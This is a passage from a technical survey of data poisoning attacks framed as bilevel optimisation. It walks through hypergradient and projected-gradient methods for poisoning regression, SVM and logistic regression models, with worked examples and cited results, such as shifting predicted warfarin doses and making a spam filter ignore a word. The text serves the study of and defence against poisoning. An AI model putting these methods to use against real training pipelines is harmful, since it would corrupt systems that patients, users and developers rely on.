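# Approximating optimal data poisoning attacks on non-linear models

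## Poisoning as an optimisation problem with training inside it

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine learning model through its training data. The attacker adds or alters training examples, and the model's owner (the victim) trains on the result without noticing. Attackers can do this because developers gather data from strangers. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) surveys the methods. Some attackers leave corrupted files on the web for scrapers to collect, while others send samples directly to a spam filter, a chatbot or a database of user profiles. *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of PDFRate, an online malware detector that invites users to confirm or dispute its classification of each file. A user who repeatedly gives false feedback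 could gradually make the detector less accurate.

An attacker can mislabel some examples at random, but a more careful one treats the choice of poison as an optimisation problem and searches for the alteration that does the most harm. This is difficult because the harm depends on a model that the victim has not trained yet.

### Training, loss and parameters

A classifier's training set is a list of pairs, each with an input $x$, such as the pixel values of an image, and a label $y$, such as the digit the image shows. The model is a formula with adjustable numbers called parameters, written together as $w$. A loss function measures the mismatch between the model's predictions and the labels as a single number, and training is the search for parameters that make this number small.

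In linear regression a closed form, an explicit formula, gives the best parameters directly. Most other models need an iterative search, usually gradient descent:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \, \nabla_w L(w_t)$$

Here $\nabla_w L$ is the gradient, the list of slopes of the loss with respect to each parameter, and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the step size. Neural network training usually starts from random parameters and computes each step on a small random batch of the data. A random seed fixes the starting values and the order of the batches, so two runs on identical data with different seeds will generally end at different parameters.

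### What the attacker wants and what the attacker may change

An indiscriminate attack aims to lower accuracy on test data as a whole, while a targeted attack aims to change the predictions on particular inputs and leave the rest unchanged. In a backdoor attack, the attacker must not only poison the training data but also plant a trigger pattern in inputs to the trained model. When there are more than two classes, Muñoz-González and colleagues also distinguish between attackers who want any error and those who want a specific one, such as handwritten 8s misclassified as 3s.

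The poisoning budget limits what the attacker may do, and papers define it in ways that are hard to compare. In *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022) let the attacker add new points and measure the budget as a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the clean training set, so a 3% budget on 60,000 images allows 1,800 poisoned ones. The attacker in *Bilevel Optimization with a Lower-level Contraction* (2022) adds no images but puts faint noise on 9,000 of the 45,000 training images of handwritten digits. In *Optimistic Bilevel Optimization with Composite Lower-Level Problem* (2026), an attacker on a regression model may change every training point, but a single budget limits the total change. In *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026) consider an attacker who shifts up to $n$ examples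 by a bounded amount each, and one who replaces up to $n$ examples with arbitrary points in the input domain. An attacker who can add noise to a fifth of the data may therefore be weaker than one who can freely choose a few per cent of it.

Lu and colleagues consider adding points the more realistic threat, because changing existing data requires breaking into the victim's database. Altering a whole dataset makes more sense when its owner wants to stop others from training on it.

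Other constraints come from the data. Somebody other than the attacker often assigns the labels, so a poisoned example has to look like it matches its label. Muñoz-González and colleagues handle this by fixing each label at the start and optimising only the input. Moreira Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt (2026), in *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression*, also fix the labels, and they allow each feature any value between 0 and 1 after rescaling. The resulting points can include values that could not occur in reality, such as a fractional value for a medical score that takes only whole numbers from 1 to 10. This relaxation gives the attacker more options, so the best attack under it raises the loss that the attacker maximises at least as much as the best attack with realistic records.

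### The bilevel problem

With these pieces in place, the indiscriminate attack that adds points takes this form:

$$\max_{D_p \in \Phi} \; L_{\text{val}}\big(w^*(D_p)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w^*(D_p) \in \arg\min_{w} \; L_{\text{train}}\big(D_{\text{tr}} \cup D_p,\, w\big)$$

$D_{\text{tr}}$ is the clean training data and $D_p$ is the poison. The set $\Phi$ contains every choice of poison that respects the budget and the other constraints. $L_{\text{train}}$ is the loss that the victim minimises, and it often includes regularisation, a penalty on large parameters. $w^*(D_p)$ denotes the parameters that minimise this loss on the clean data and poison together, so they depend on $D_p$. $L_{\text{val}}$ is the trained model's loss on a clean validation set that the attacker holds as a stand-in for the test data.

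Data poisoning is a bilevel problem, an optimisation problem whose constraint is that another optimisation problem has been solved. The victim's training is the inner problem and the attacker's choice of poison is the outer problem. Lu and colleagues describe this as a Stackelberg game, a model from economics in which a leader moves first and a follower then responds as well as possible. The attacker is the leader, and the victim is a follower who doesn't know there is a game.

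A targeted attack changes only the outer objective. The attacker pairs the target input with the wrong label they want the model to predict, and minimises the loss on that pair. If the attacker alters existing examples instead of adding new ones, the altered training set replaces $D_{\text{tr}} \cup D_p$.

### Parameters that the attacker does not have

The attacker faces two separate obstacles to finding $w^*(D_p)$. The parameters do not exist until the victim trains on the poison, and the attacker may not know enough about the victim to reproduce that training.

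Muñoz-González and colleagues define perfect knowledge as knowing the training data, the features, the learning algorithm with its loss, and the trained parameters. Even an attacker who knows all of this has only the parameters trained on clean data. The attacker needs the parameters that training will produce after the poison is added, and needs new ones for each version of the poison they consider.

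Authors disagree about what else perfect knowledge includes. *Regularisation Can Mitigate Poisoning Attacks* (2020) adds any defence that the victim uses. Lu and colleagues add the test data, and call an attack training-only if the attacker knows the training data, the model and the training procedure but not the test data. Sosnin and colleagues assume that the attacker also knows the initial parameters and the order of the batches. This last assumption matters a lot for neural networks because their training loss can have many minimisers, in which case the formula above does not determine which one the victim will reach. Sosnin and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by replacing the $\arg\min$ with a function $M$ representing one exact training run, including its seed.

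An attacker with limited knowledge lacks some of these facts and has to train a surrogate model in place of the victim's. Muñoz-González and colleagues distinguish two cases. In the first, the attacker knows the algorithm but not the data, and trains on surrogate data collected from a similar source. In the second, the attacker has the data but not the algorithm, and trains a different kind of learner as the surrogate. They also include in the second case an attacker who knows the victim's algorithm but cannot solve the optimisation problem for it, and so attacks a simpler model instead.

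Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, use terms from computer security: white-box for full knowledge, grey-box for partial knowledge, and black-box for an attacker who can only query the model and watch its outputs. When an attacker uses a surrogate model, the attack's success depends on transfer, which is the effect that poison made for one model has on another. *The Hammer and the Nut* (2021) cites earlier work in which indiscriminate attacks of this kind did great damage when the surrogate and the victim's model were similarly complex.

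### The hypergradient

Trying every possible poison is hopeless for all but tiny problems, so most attacks follow a slope. The slope in question is the hypergradient, the gradient of the attacker's objective with respect to the poisoned data, including the effect through training. For one poisoned input $x_p$, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_{x_p} L_{\text{val}} = \left(\frac{\partial w^*}{\partial x_p}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_w L_{\text{val}}(w^*)$$

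The factor on the right is the ordinary gradient of the validation loss at the trained parameters, which any deep learning library can compute. Muñoz-González and colleagues include a further term for cases in which the poison enters the validation loss directly, as it can in some support vector machines, where the trained model's formula includes training points. In a neural network the poison affects the validation loss only through $w^*$, so, as Lu and colleagues note, an attacker who holds the parameters constant and differentiates the validation loss with respect to the poison gets a gradient of zero.

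The hard term is $\partial w^* / \partial x_p$, the change in the trained weights per small change in the poisoned input. Part of the difficulty is its size. A linear classifier for ten digits in 28-by-28-pixel images has 7,840 weights, so the matrix for one poisoned image has 7,840 × 784 entries, or about 6.1 million. But the attacker needs only the product of this matrix with the easy factor.

For example, suppose a model has a single parameter $w$, which training chooses to minimise the summed squared distance to the data, and that 99 clean points average zero. The best $w$ is the mean of the data, so adding one poisoned point $x_p$ gives $w^* = x_p/100$ and $\partial w^*/\partial x_p = 1/100$. If the validation points also average zero, their mean squared error is $w^{*2}$ plus a constant, and the hypergradient is $2w^* \times 1/100$. At $x_p = 1$ the hypergradient is 0.0002, and its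 positive sign means that increasing $x_p$ does more harm.

Deep networks have no such formula for $w^*$, and the published attacks differ mainly in how they work without one. Implicit differentiation obtains the hypergradient from the conditions that hold at a trained optimum, without following the training steps. Unrolling differentiates through those steps, and truncation saves computation by stopping the simulated training, or the differentiation through it, early. Goldblum and colleagues observe that the early attacks on classical models required solving the inner problem exactly, whereas attacks on neural networks have had to solve it approximately.

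### The attack loop and projection

Muñoz-González and colleagues set out the loop that gradient-based attacks share, up to variations:

1. Train the model on the clean data together with the current poison, which yields $w^*$.
2. Compute the hypergradient at those parameters.
3. Move the poison a small step in the direction of the hypergradient.
4. Project the result back into the allowed set $\Phi$, and return to training.

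The loop ends when another round barely improves the attacker's objective. Their version adjusts a single point. For several points, the attacker makes repeated passes, optimising each point in turn while holding the others fixed. Later methods update all the poisoning points at once.

Steps 3 and 4 together are projected gradient descent (PGD), or strictly its ascent version, since this attacker is maximising:

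$$x_p \leftarrow \Pi_\Phi\big(x_p + \eta \, \nabla_{x_p} L_{\text{val}}\big)$$

$\Pi_\Phi$ stands for projection, which replaces a point outside $\Phi$ with the nearest point inside it. If every feature must lie between 0 and 1, projection turns a value of 1.2 into 1 and leaves 0.7 as it is. If the budget limits how much each pixel can change, projection cuts any larger change back to the limit. This kind of projection takes almost no computation. Most of the computation goes into training, because the loop as written requires a new training run for every update to the poison.

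### What "optimal" means, and why a search may miss it

An optimal attack is a global maximum of the outer problem, meaning that no other poison in $\Phi$ produces a higher value of the attacker's objective. Optimality is relative to the budget, the training procedure and the objective. Gradient attacks maximise a loss because it has usable slopes, but readers mostly care about accuracy, and the two do not always change together. When Moreira Costa and colleagues attacked a spam filter, most of the fall in test accuracy had occurred by a budget of 5%, but the loss being maximised kept rising, from about 908 at that budget to 998 at 20%.

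Gradient ascent finds a local maximum, which can be a poor attack. Suppose the poisoned point in the one-parameter example can range from −10 to 5. A search that starts at $x_p = 1$ moves to 5 and stops there, with an added validation loss of 0.0025. The best attack is at −10, where the added loss is 0.01, four times as much. The outer problem has two peaks even though the inner problem has only one parameter and one minimum.

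Realistic problems have the same defect. The regularised logistic regression that Moreira Costa and colleagues study has a single best $w$ for any poison, but the equation that defines this $w$ multiplies the attacker's features by the model's coefficients, so the attack problem is nonconvex. They ran a local solver from five random starting points and kept the best result, with no guarantee that it was optimal. Goldblum and colleagues credit Mei and Zhu (2015) with proving that the bilevel approach yields optimal attacks on simple models, but Moreira Costa and colleagues point out that Mei and Zhu's attack on logistic regression came without a certificate of global optimality.

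A global solver can, in principle, certify that an attack is optimal. It tracks the value of the best attack found so far and an upper bound on the value of any attack. When the two are equal, the best attack found is optimal. If the bound is 20% above the best attack, the optimum is at most 20% better. Sosnin and colleagues encoded an entire training run for such a solver, including every gradient step, and used it to search for the worst possible set of flipped labels. The model was a single linear layer with 100 training points. Within an hour, the solver could prove optimality only for fewer than six flips. The number of combinations grows quickly, from about 75 million ways to pick five labels out of 100 to 1.2 billion ways to pick six.

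Nothing comparable is available for a deep network, so an attack found by local search shows only that at least this much damage is possible. If the damage is small, the model may be robust or the search may have been weak. Muñoz-González and colleagues justify the perfect-knowledge setting as a worst-case evaluation that exposes upper bounds on the damage, but only a global optimum or a proven ceiling would supply such a bound.

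## Linear regression, where the trained parameters have a formula

Linear regression predicts a number, such as a house price, as a weighted sum of an input's features. An attacker who knows the training data can use a formula to calculate exactly which weights any given poison will produce, without simulating the training. Choosing the best poison can still be hard, because the formula only gives the weights for a poison the attacker has already chosen.

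### Formulas for the weights and for the hypergradient

Let each row of a matrix $X$ hold the features of one clean training example, and let the vector $y$ hold the responses, the numbers that the model should predict. Ridge regression minimises the sum of squared errors plus a penalty on large weights:

$$\min_w \; \|Xw - y\|^2 + \lambda \|w\|^2$$

Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives ordinary least squares. The function being minimised is bowl-shaped, so its lowest point is where the gradient equals zero:

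$$X^\top (Xw - y) + \lambda w = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad w_0 = A X^\top y, \qquad A = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1}$$

$I$ is the identity matrix, and $w_0$ denotes the weights trained on clean data. The inverse always exists when $\lambda$ is positive, but without the penalty it exists only if no feature is an exact linear combination of the others.

A poisoned point with features $x_p$ and response $y_p$ adds $x_p x_p^\top$ to $X^\top X$ and $y_p x_p$ to $X^\top y$. The Sherman–Morrison formula, a standard identity for updating an inverse, then gives the poisoned weights:

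$$w^* = w_0 + \frac{y_p - x_p^\top w_0}{1 + x_p^\top A x_p} \, A x_p$$

The numerator is the clean model's error on the poisoned point. If the clean model already predicts the point exactly, adding it changes nothing.

For the hypergradient, the attacker needs the derivative of $w^*$ with respect to the poison. The poisoned weights satisfy

$$(A^{-1} + x_p x_p^\top)\, w^* = X^\top y + y_p x_p$$

and the two sides must stay equal as the poison moves. Differentiating both sides gives

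$$\frac{\partial w^*}{\partial x_p} = (A^{-1} + x_p x_p^\top)^{-1} \big[ (y_p - x_p^\top w^*)\, I - x_p w^{*\top} \big], \qquad \frac{\partial w^*}{\partial y_p} = (A^{-1} + x_p x_p^\top)^{-1} x_p$$

This is a simple case of implicit differentiation, which also works for models whose weights have no closed form. Either derivative is the missing factor in the chain rule for the hypergradient.

The attacker wants a formula for the best poison, and neither of these provides one. A convex outer problem would be enough, which for a maximisation means that the objective curves downwards everywhere and any local peak is the highest. But the poisoned weights are a ratio with the poison's features squared in both numerator and denominator, and the attacker's loss squares that ratio, so the objective can have several peaks.

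The response is easier to choose than the features. For fixed features, $w^*$ changes linearly with $y_p$, so the squared error on clean data is a convex function of $y_p$. It is therefore largest at one end of the range of $y_p$, so the attacker only has to try the two extreme responses.

### A worked example

Suppose the clean points are (1, 1) and (2, 2), and the model is $y = wx$ with no penalty. The clean fit is perfect, with $w = 1$. The attacker adds one point $(x, -2)$ and may choose $x$ between 0 and 2. Here $X^\top X = 5$ and $X^\top y = 5$, so

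$$w(x) = \frac{5 - 2x}{5 + x^2}, \qquad \frac{dw}{dx} = \frac{-2 - 2x\,w(x)}{5 + x^2}$$

At $x = 1$ the weight is 0.5 and its derivative is −0.5, so moving the poison to 1.1 should lower the weight by about 0.05, to 0.45. The exact new value is 0.451.

Suppose the attacker maximises the total squared error on the two clean points, which is $5(1 - w)^2$. At $x = 1$ this error is 1.25 and the hypergradient is 2.5, so a step with learning rate 0.2 moves the poison to $x = 1.5$. The next step would move it to about 2.06, and projection brings it back to 2. The best attack is $x = 2$, because $w$ falls as $x$ increases across the whole range. There $w = 1/9$ and the error is 3.95.

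If $x$ may instead lie anywhere between −2 and 2, the error has a second peak near $x = -0.85$, where the weight is 1.17 and the error is only 0.15. A search with small steps that starts between −2 and 0 ends at this peak, although the error at $x = 2$ is 27 times as large. A search that starts at exactly 0 never moves, because the model there still fits the clean data perfectly, which makes the hypergradient zero.

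### A single point with a provably optimal position

*Optimal Feature Manipulation Attacks Against Linear Regression*, by Li, Lai and Cui, derives a formula for the optimal attack in at least one useful case. The attacker adds one data point to push a single weight as low or as high as possible. Analysts often read a weight near zero as evidence that a feature doesn't matter, so this attack can change the conclusions they draw from a regression as well as its predictions.

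The budget is a limit $\eta$ on the length of the whole point, features and response together: $\|x_p\|^2 + y_p^2 \le \eta^2$. From the update formula above, the change in the $i$-th weight is

$$\frac{a^\top x_p \,(y_p - x_p^\top w_0)}{1 + x_p^\top A x_p}$$

where $a$ is the $i$-th column of $A$. This is a ratio of two quadratic functions of the poison, and it isn't convex. Li and colleagues solve it as follows:

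1. Write the poisoned point as $u = (x_p, y_p) = z/s$, and choose the scale $s$ so that $s^2 + z_x^\top A z_x = 1$, where $z_x$ is the feature part of $z$. The denominator then cancels and leaves a plain quadratic, $\tfrac{1}{2} z^\top Q z$, for a known matrix $Q$.
2. The budget becomes $z^\top z \le \eta^2 s^2$. Substituting for $s^2$ turns it into a single quadratic constraint on $z$, which describes an ellipsoid:

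$$z^\top z + \eta^2 z_x^\top A z_x \le \eta^2$$

3. The result is a quadratically constrained quadratic program, meaning a problem whose objective and constraint are both quadratic. It still looks nonconvex, because $Q$ has a negative eigenvalue. But a problem with one constraint of this kind has the same optimal value as a related convex problem, its dual. This is the hidden convex structure.
4. The optimality conditions then reduce to an eigenvalue calculation. After rescaling by the constraint, $Q$ has exactly one negative eigenvalue $\xi_{\min}$ and one positive eigenvalue $\xi_{\max}$. The lowest weight that the attacker can reach is the clean weight plus $\eta^2 \xi_{\min}$, and the highest is the clean weight plus $\eta^2 \xi_{\max}$.

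In the worked example, the point (2, −2) has a squared length of 8. If the attacker may use any point up to that length, the eigenvalue formula gives a minimum weight of 0.1085, slightly below 1/9, at roughly (2.1, −1.9). The opposite point (−2.1, 1.9) gives the same weight, so the problem has two global optima, and the formula finds both without a search.

The guarantee depends on the budget being a single joint limit on the length of the point, which becomes one quadratic constraint. A separate range for every feature is a more common choice, but it would add many more constraints, and the argument would no longer apply. The guarantee also depends on the attacker targeting only one weight. The argument also holds for ridge regression, since the penalty only changes $A$.

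Li and colleagues also consider an attacker who wants to change one weight while disturbing the others as little as possible. The objective is then a ratio of fourth-degree polynomials, which has no such formula. They solve a series of convex approximations whose solutions approach the global optimum, and in their experiments an early one was always enough. They used 536 records of Istanbul Stock Exchange returns, with seven international indexes as features.

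Li and colleagues also ran projected gradient descent from 100 random starting points. When the aim was to enlarge a weight, the best run came close to the optimum, but the average run was much worse. When the aim was to shrink a weight, the average run did worse as the budget grew beyond about 0.7. A larger budget can't make the optimum worse, so the search caused this decline. They attribute it to gradient descent's tendency to finish on the boundary of the allowed set.

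An attacker who changes existing features instead of adding a point can distort a weight without limit once the budget reaches the smallest singular value of $X$, which is small when the features are nearly redundant. A change of that size can make $X^\top X$ impossible to invert, and the weight grows without bound as the change approaches this point. This threshold was only 0.053 for the stock data. For smaller budgets, Li and colleagues alternate between optimising two parts of the change, and they prove convergence only to a critical point, which may not be the best attack.

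### Several points at once

With several poisoned points, the attacker can no longer reduce the problem to one simple ratio. The attacker can instead give a solver the equation that defines the trained weights and solve for the poison and the weights together. *Design of Poisoning Attacks on Linear Regression Using Bilevel Optimization* (2021) does this with a commercial solver, generating all the poisoned points at once.

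The reformulation replaces the inner problem with a difficult equation. In the worked example, this equation is $(5 + x^2)\,w = 5 - 2x$, where $x$ and $w$ are both unknown, so the term $x^2 w$ is a product of three unknown factors. Guedes-Ayala, Schewe and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Poisoning Attacks against Ridge Regression Models with Categorical Features*, encounter the same kind of product for every feature of every poisoned point. A global solver can handle these products only if every variable has a known bound, so Guedes-Ayala and colleagues also use the closed form to calculate a limit on how far the poison can move the weights.

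A dataset usually represents a categorical feature, such as neighbourhood, as a group of columns, exactly one of which contains a 1. Earlier attacks optimised these columns as if they could take any value and then rounded the result. Guedes-Ayala and colleagues instead choose directly among the valid categories, and their method produced larger errors than the previous benchmark on both datasets they tried. However, the method is a heuristic. According to Moreira Costa and colleagues, only toy examples of the exact problem could be solved to global optimality.

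More structure in the regression problem can make the best attack easier to find. *Mathematical Foundations of Poisoning Attacks on Linear Regression over Cumulative Distribution Functions* (2026) studies a one-feature regression that predicts the rank of a key in a sorted list. The paper proves that the best poison for a relaxed version of the attack uses the whole budget. Under one condition, this poison consists of copies of a single key, and in another case, it consists of the first and last keys.

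### Gradient attacks on real datasets

For ordinary regression problems with many features and many poisoned points, attackers go back to following the hypergradient. *Manipulating Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues, 2018) was the first systematic study of such attacks on regression. It covered attacks on ordinary least squares, ridge regression, LASSO (which penalises the absolute values of the weights) and the elastic net (which combines the LASSO and ridge penalties).

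LASSO's weights generally have no closed form, but the hypergradient still has a formula, which comes from the optimality conditions and can be evaluated once a solver has found the weights. The formula treats the penalty as having no curvature, which is true except at zero, where the absolute value has a kink. This exception matters because LASSO sets many weights to exactly zero.

Earlier gradient attacks targeted classifiers and kept each poisoned label fixed. A regression response is a number, so Jagielski and colleagues could optimise it jointly with the features, using both derivatives above. They started each search from copies of random training points and tried two ways of setting the initial responses, either reflecting them ($1 - y$) or reflecting them and then rounding to 0 or 1. They also tried two objectives for the attacker, the squared error on the clean training data plus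 the model's penalty, and the squared error on a separate validation set.

The three datasets covered doses of the anticoagulant warfarin for 5,700 patients, interest rates on loans from the Lending Club platform, and the sale prices of 1,460 houses. The experiments used 1,400 records from each. All features and responses lay between 0 and 1, and poisoned records made up 4% to 20% of the training set. The baseline was an older attack on classifiers, which Jagielski and colleagues adapted to regression.

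Their optimised attack produced a mean squared error up to 6.83 times that of the baseline and up to 155.7 times that of an unpoisoned model. The practical effect is clearer in the warfarin data, where 20% poison changed the dose predicted by LASSO by at least 139% for half the patients. With 8% poison, the dose changed by at least 75% for half of them.

Jagielski and colleagues give joint optimisation much of the credit, but their results for LASSO on the house data don't clearly support this. These are the errors at 20% poison:

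| Starting response | What the attack optimises | Attacker's objective | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflected | Features (baseline) | Training error | 0.054 |
| Reflected | Features and response | Training error | 0.052 |
| Reflected | Features and response | Validation error | 0.369 |
| Reflected and rounded | Features | Training error | 0.172 |
| Reflected and rounded | Features and response | Training error | 0.172 |

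Optimising the response as well as the features made almost no difference when the attacker maximised training error. The large gain came with the switch to validation error, but no run optimises the features alone against that objective, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from optimising the response. Rounding the starting response alone tripled the error. This fits the earlier result that the best response lies at one end of its range, since an attack that starts there gains little from moving it.

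Jagielski and colleagues also designed a statistical attack that skips the inner problem. It samples points from a normal distribution with the mean and covariance of the training data, rounds the features to 0 or 1, and chooses whichever extreme response gives the larger error. The attacker has to query the model but doesn't need to know how it was trained. On the house data, this attack took about a tenth of a second, while the optimised attack took 337 seconds for ridge regression and 408 seconds for LASSO.

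The optimised attack usually did more damage. But on the loan data with LASSO, the statistical attack produced an 11% higher error. Both attacks choose from the same set of allowed points, so this result suggests the gradient search stopped at a local peak. Part of the gap could also come from measuring the damage on test data that neither attack had optimised against.

The transfer experiments also suggest that the attack was not optimal, since an optimal attacker shouldn't benefit from knowing less. When the attacker optimised the poison on substitute data, the error for LASSO on the house data was 1.78 times the error from an attack that used the real training data. The effect was not consistent, however. For ridge regression on the same dataset, the transferred attack produced less than half the original attack's error.

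All of these attacks assume a victim who fits an ordinary regression. The same study proposes a defence, TRIM, which repeatedly refits the model to the points with the smallest errors. In most of the experiments, TRIM kept the error within 1% of the unpoisoned model's. This is a strong result against this poison, but the attacker had optimised the poison for a victim without TRIM. An attacker who expected TRIM would have a different inner problem to solve.

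*With Great Dispersion Comes Greater Resilience* (Wen, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) keeps the same gradient search but changes what the attacker maximises. The new objective compares the loss on the combined clean and poisoned data with the loss on the clean data alone, and the paper reports larger errors for the same share of poison. One drawback is that the combined loss includes the model's errors on the poisoned points. In the worked example, a poisoned point at (0, −2) adds 4 to the total squared error, even though it leaves the weight at 1 and so doesn't harm predictions on clean data.

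### Penalties with kinks

The LASSO and elastic net penalties have a kink at zero, which causes trouble for any gradient-based method. As the poison changes, a weight can reach zero and stay there, and the hypergradient jumps when this happens. In *Optimistic Bilevel Optimization with Composite Lower-Level Problem*, Solla and Royset propose a general method for inner problems of this kind and test it on an elastic net.

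They replace the kinked part of the inner problem's loss with its Moreau envelope, a smooth approximation, and add a small extra penalty on the squared weights. The modified inner problem has exactly one solution for any poison, and its hypergradient exists almost everywhere. Near a former kink, a single hypergradient can still give a poor search direction, so the method calculates several at random nearby points and combines them into one direction. The smoothing and the extra penalty both shrink towards zero as the search proceeds.

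The attacker in their experiment may change every response but none of the features. With ridge regression, this attack would have a global solution because the weights would depend linearly on the changes. The attacker would then be maximising a quadratic under one quadratic constraint, a problem with the same hidden convex structure that Li and colleagues used. With the elastic net, the absolute-value penalty breaks the linear relationship between the changes and the weights.

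The data were synthetic, with 50 features, 100 training points and 100 validation points. The budget limited the sum of the squared changes to about 3% of the sum of the squared responses. The square root of 0.03 is about 0.17, so a typical change could be about 17% of the size of a typical response.

On average over five datasets, the attack roughly doubled the validation error, from 8.48 to 16.8. The theory requires 101 sampled hypergradients per step at this size, and a run with that many took 34.3 seconds on a laptop. With only five samples, the method took 2.9 seconds and reached an error of 17.0, so it seems to need fewer samples in practice than the theory requires. A random search over 2,000 allowed changes took 26.2 seconds and reached only 11.3.

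Solla and Royset prove that, under certain conditions, the search approaches stationary points, where no small allowed change to the poison would improve the attack to first order. Such a point may be a minor peak like the one at −0.85 in the worked example. Their proof does not limit how many steps this takes. They compared the attack only with random search and did not calculate an upper bound on the possible damage.

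## Support vector machines and logistic regression: differentiating the optimality conditions

Logistic regression and support vector machines (SVMs) are classifiers with no formula for their trained parameters. Their training loss is still convex, or bowl-shaped, as in linear regression, so a solver can find the parameters for any given poison. But the solver's output doesn't show how the parameters would change if the poison changed. The attacker can work this out from the equations that the trained parameters satisfy.

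### The hypergradient without a formula for the weights

Logistic regression adds up an input's weighted features and converts the total into a probability with the function $\sigma(a) = 1/(1+e^{-a})$. If the two classes have labels +1 and −1, the training loss with a penalty of strength $\mu$ is

$$L_{\text{train}}(w) = \sum_i \log\big(1 + e^{-y_i w^\top x_i}\big) + \frac{\mu}{2}\|w\|^2$$

At the minimum, the gradient of this loss with respect to the weights is zero, which is called the stationarity condition. For training problems with constraints, the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions replace it. They assign each constraint a multiplier, a number that can be nonzero only if the constraint holds with equality at the solution.

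Suppose the attacker moves a poisoned input $x_p$ slightly and the victim retrains. The gradient was zero before the move and is zero again afterwards, so its total change must be zero:

$$H \, \frac{\partial w^*}{\partial x_p} + B = 0, \qquad B = \frac{\partial}{\partial x_p} \nabla_w L_{\text{train}}$$

$H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss with respect to the parameters, and it describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. $B$ is the change in the gradient that the poison would cause if the weights stayed still. Solving for the derivative and putting it into the chain rule gives the hypergradient:

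$$\frac{\partial w^*}{\partial x_p} = -H^{-1}B, \qquad \nabla_{x_p} L_{\text{val}} = -B^\top H^{-1} \nabla_w L_{\text{val}}(w^*)$$

This is the general form of implicit differentiation, and it requires an invertible Hessian. The Hessian of regularised logistic regression is always invertible, because the penalty adds $\mu$ to the curvature in every direction.

For example, take a model with one weight, $\mu = 1$, and two clean examples: an input of 1 with label +1 and an input of −1 with label −1. Training gives a weight of 0.675. The attacker adds an input of 1 with label −1, and the weight falls to 0.287. At this point $H$ is 1.735 and $B$ is 0.641, so the weight changes by −0.370 per unit that the poison moves. If the poison moves to 1.1, the derivative predicts a weight of 0.250, and retraining gives the same value to three decimal places. If it moves to 2, the derivative predicts −0.083,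 but retraining gives exactly 0. The derivative is reliable only for small steps, so the attack loop retrains after each one.

### Support vector machines and their kernels

An SVM looks for the boundary with the widest margin between two classes and penalises training points that violate the margin. Its decision function is

$$f(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i y_i K(x_i, x) + b$$

where each $\alpha_i$ is a multiplier between 0 and a constant $C$. The kernel $K$ measures the similarity of two inputs. With the linear kernel, which is a dot product, the boundary is flat. The radial basis function (RBF) kernel decreases with distance and gives a curved boundary. Training is convex with either kernel, so a non-linear classifier does not by itself make the inner problem non-convex.

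The KKT conditions divide the training points into three groups. Reserve points lie outside the margin, have $\alpha_i = 0$ and do not affect the boundary. Margin support vectors lie exactly on the margin, and error support vectors violate it and have $\alpha_i = C$.

Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, used these conditions to compute a hypergradient. Every margin support vector satisfies $y_i f(x_i) = 1$, and the multipliers satisfy $\sum_i \alpha_i y_i = 0$. Differentiating both equations with respect to one feature $u$ of the poison gives a linear system:

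$$\begin{bmatrix} 0 & y_s^\top \\ y_s & Q_{ss} \end{bmatrix} \begin{bmatrix} \partial b / \partial u \\ \partial \alpha_s / \partial u \end{bmatrix} = -\begin{bmatrix} 0 \\ \partial Q_{sp} / \partial u \end{bmatrix} \alpha_p$$

Here $Q_{ij} = y_i y_j K(x_i, x_j)$, the subscript $s$ marks the margin support vectors, and $p$ marks the poisoned point. The system has one equation for each margin support vector and one more for $b$, so it is usually small.

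The position of the poison enters the gradient only through derivatives of the kernel, so the attacker can optimise an actual input even when the boundary is curved. Earlier attacks on non-linear kernels produced points in the kernel's internal feature space, and an attacker has no practical way to turn such points into inputs.

The equations hold only while every point stays in its group, so Biggio and colleagues take small steps of fixed length and update the SVM after each one. The search can also stall if the poisoned point becomes a reserve point, because $\alpha_p$ and the hypergradient are then both zero.

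They tested both kernels on synthetic two-dimensional data with 25 training points per class. In two dimensions they could train an SVM for every possible position of the poison and map the resulting error. The search reached a good local maximum with each kernel, and with the RBF kernel it happened to reach the highest classification error in the area.

Biggio and colleagues tested the attack on real images only with the linear kernel, training SVMs to distinguish pairs of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. Each run started from a real image with its label flipped. In the runs they show, one optimised point raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%, much more than the flipped label alone did. That point made up about 1% of the data, since the training sets held only 100 images. Results varied widely between random samples.

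### Steering a model towards chosen weights

Mei and Zhu (2015), in *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners*, generalised the method to other convex learners. They replace the inner problem with its KKT conditions, which leaves a single optimisation problem with those conditions as constraints. They then take projected gradient steps along the hypergradient. Their method works for continuous changes to the data but not for label flips.

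Their attacker can alter the features of every training example and wants the model to learn particular weights. The objective is the distance between the learned weights and these target weights, plus a penalty on the total change to the data, which they call effort.

In one experiment, the victim trained an SVM on 1,600 wines with 11 measured features, and the attacker wanted alcohol to look like the only feature related to quality. The attack reached the desired weights with an effort of 370, compared with 515 for a baseline that moved each wine to the nearest position consistent with those weights. In another experiment, the attacker wanted a logistic regression spam filter trained on 4,601 emails to ignore the word "credit". The attack required an effort of 232, compared with 390 for setting the frequency of that word to zero in every email.

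Both baselines are crude, so beating them doesn't show that the attacks are optimal. Mei and Zhu report a proof that their SVM attack problem is convex, which would guarantee a global optimum for that attack but not for the one on logistic regression.

### Poisoning a linear classifier without the bilevel problem

Cinà and colleagues argue in *The Hammer and the Nut* that an attacker on a linear classifier doesn't need any of this machinery. Their heuristic, Beta Poisoning, looks for the place where examples of one class are densest and puts points with the other class's label there. The two classes then overlap, and no flat boundary can separate them. The attacker maximises an estimate of density,

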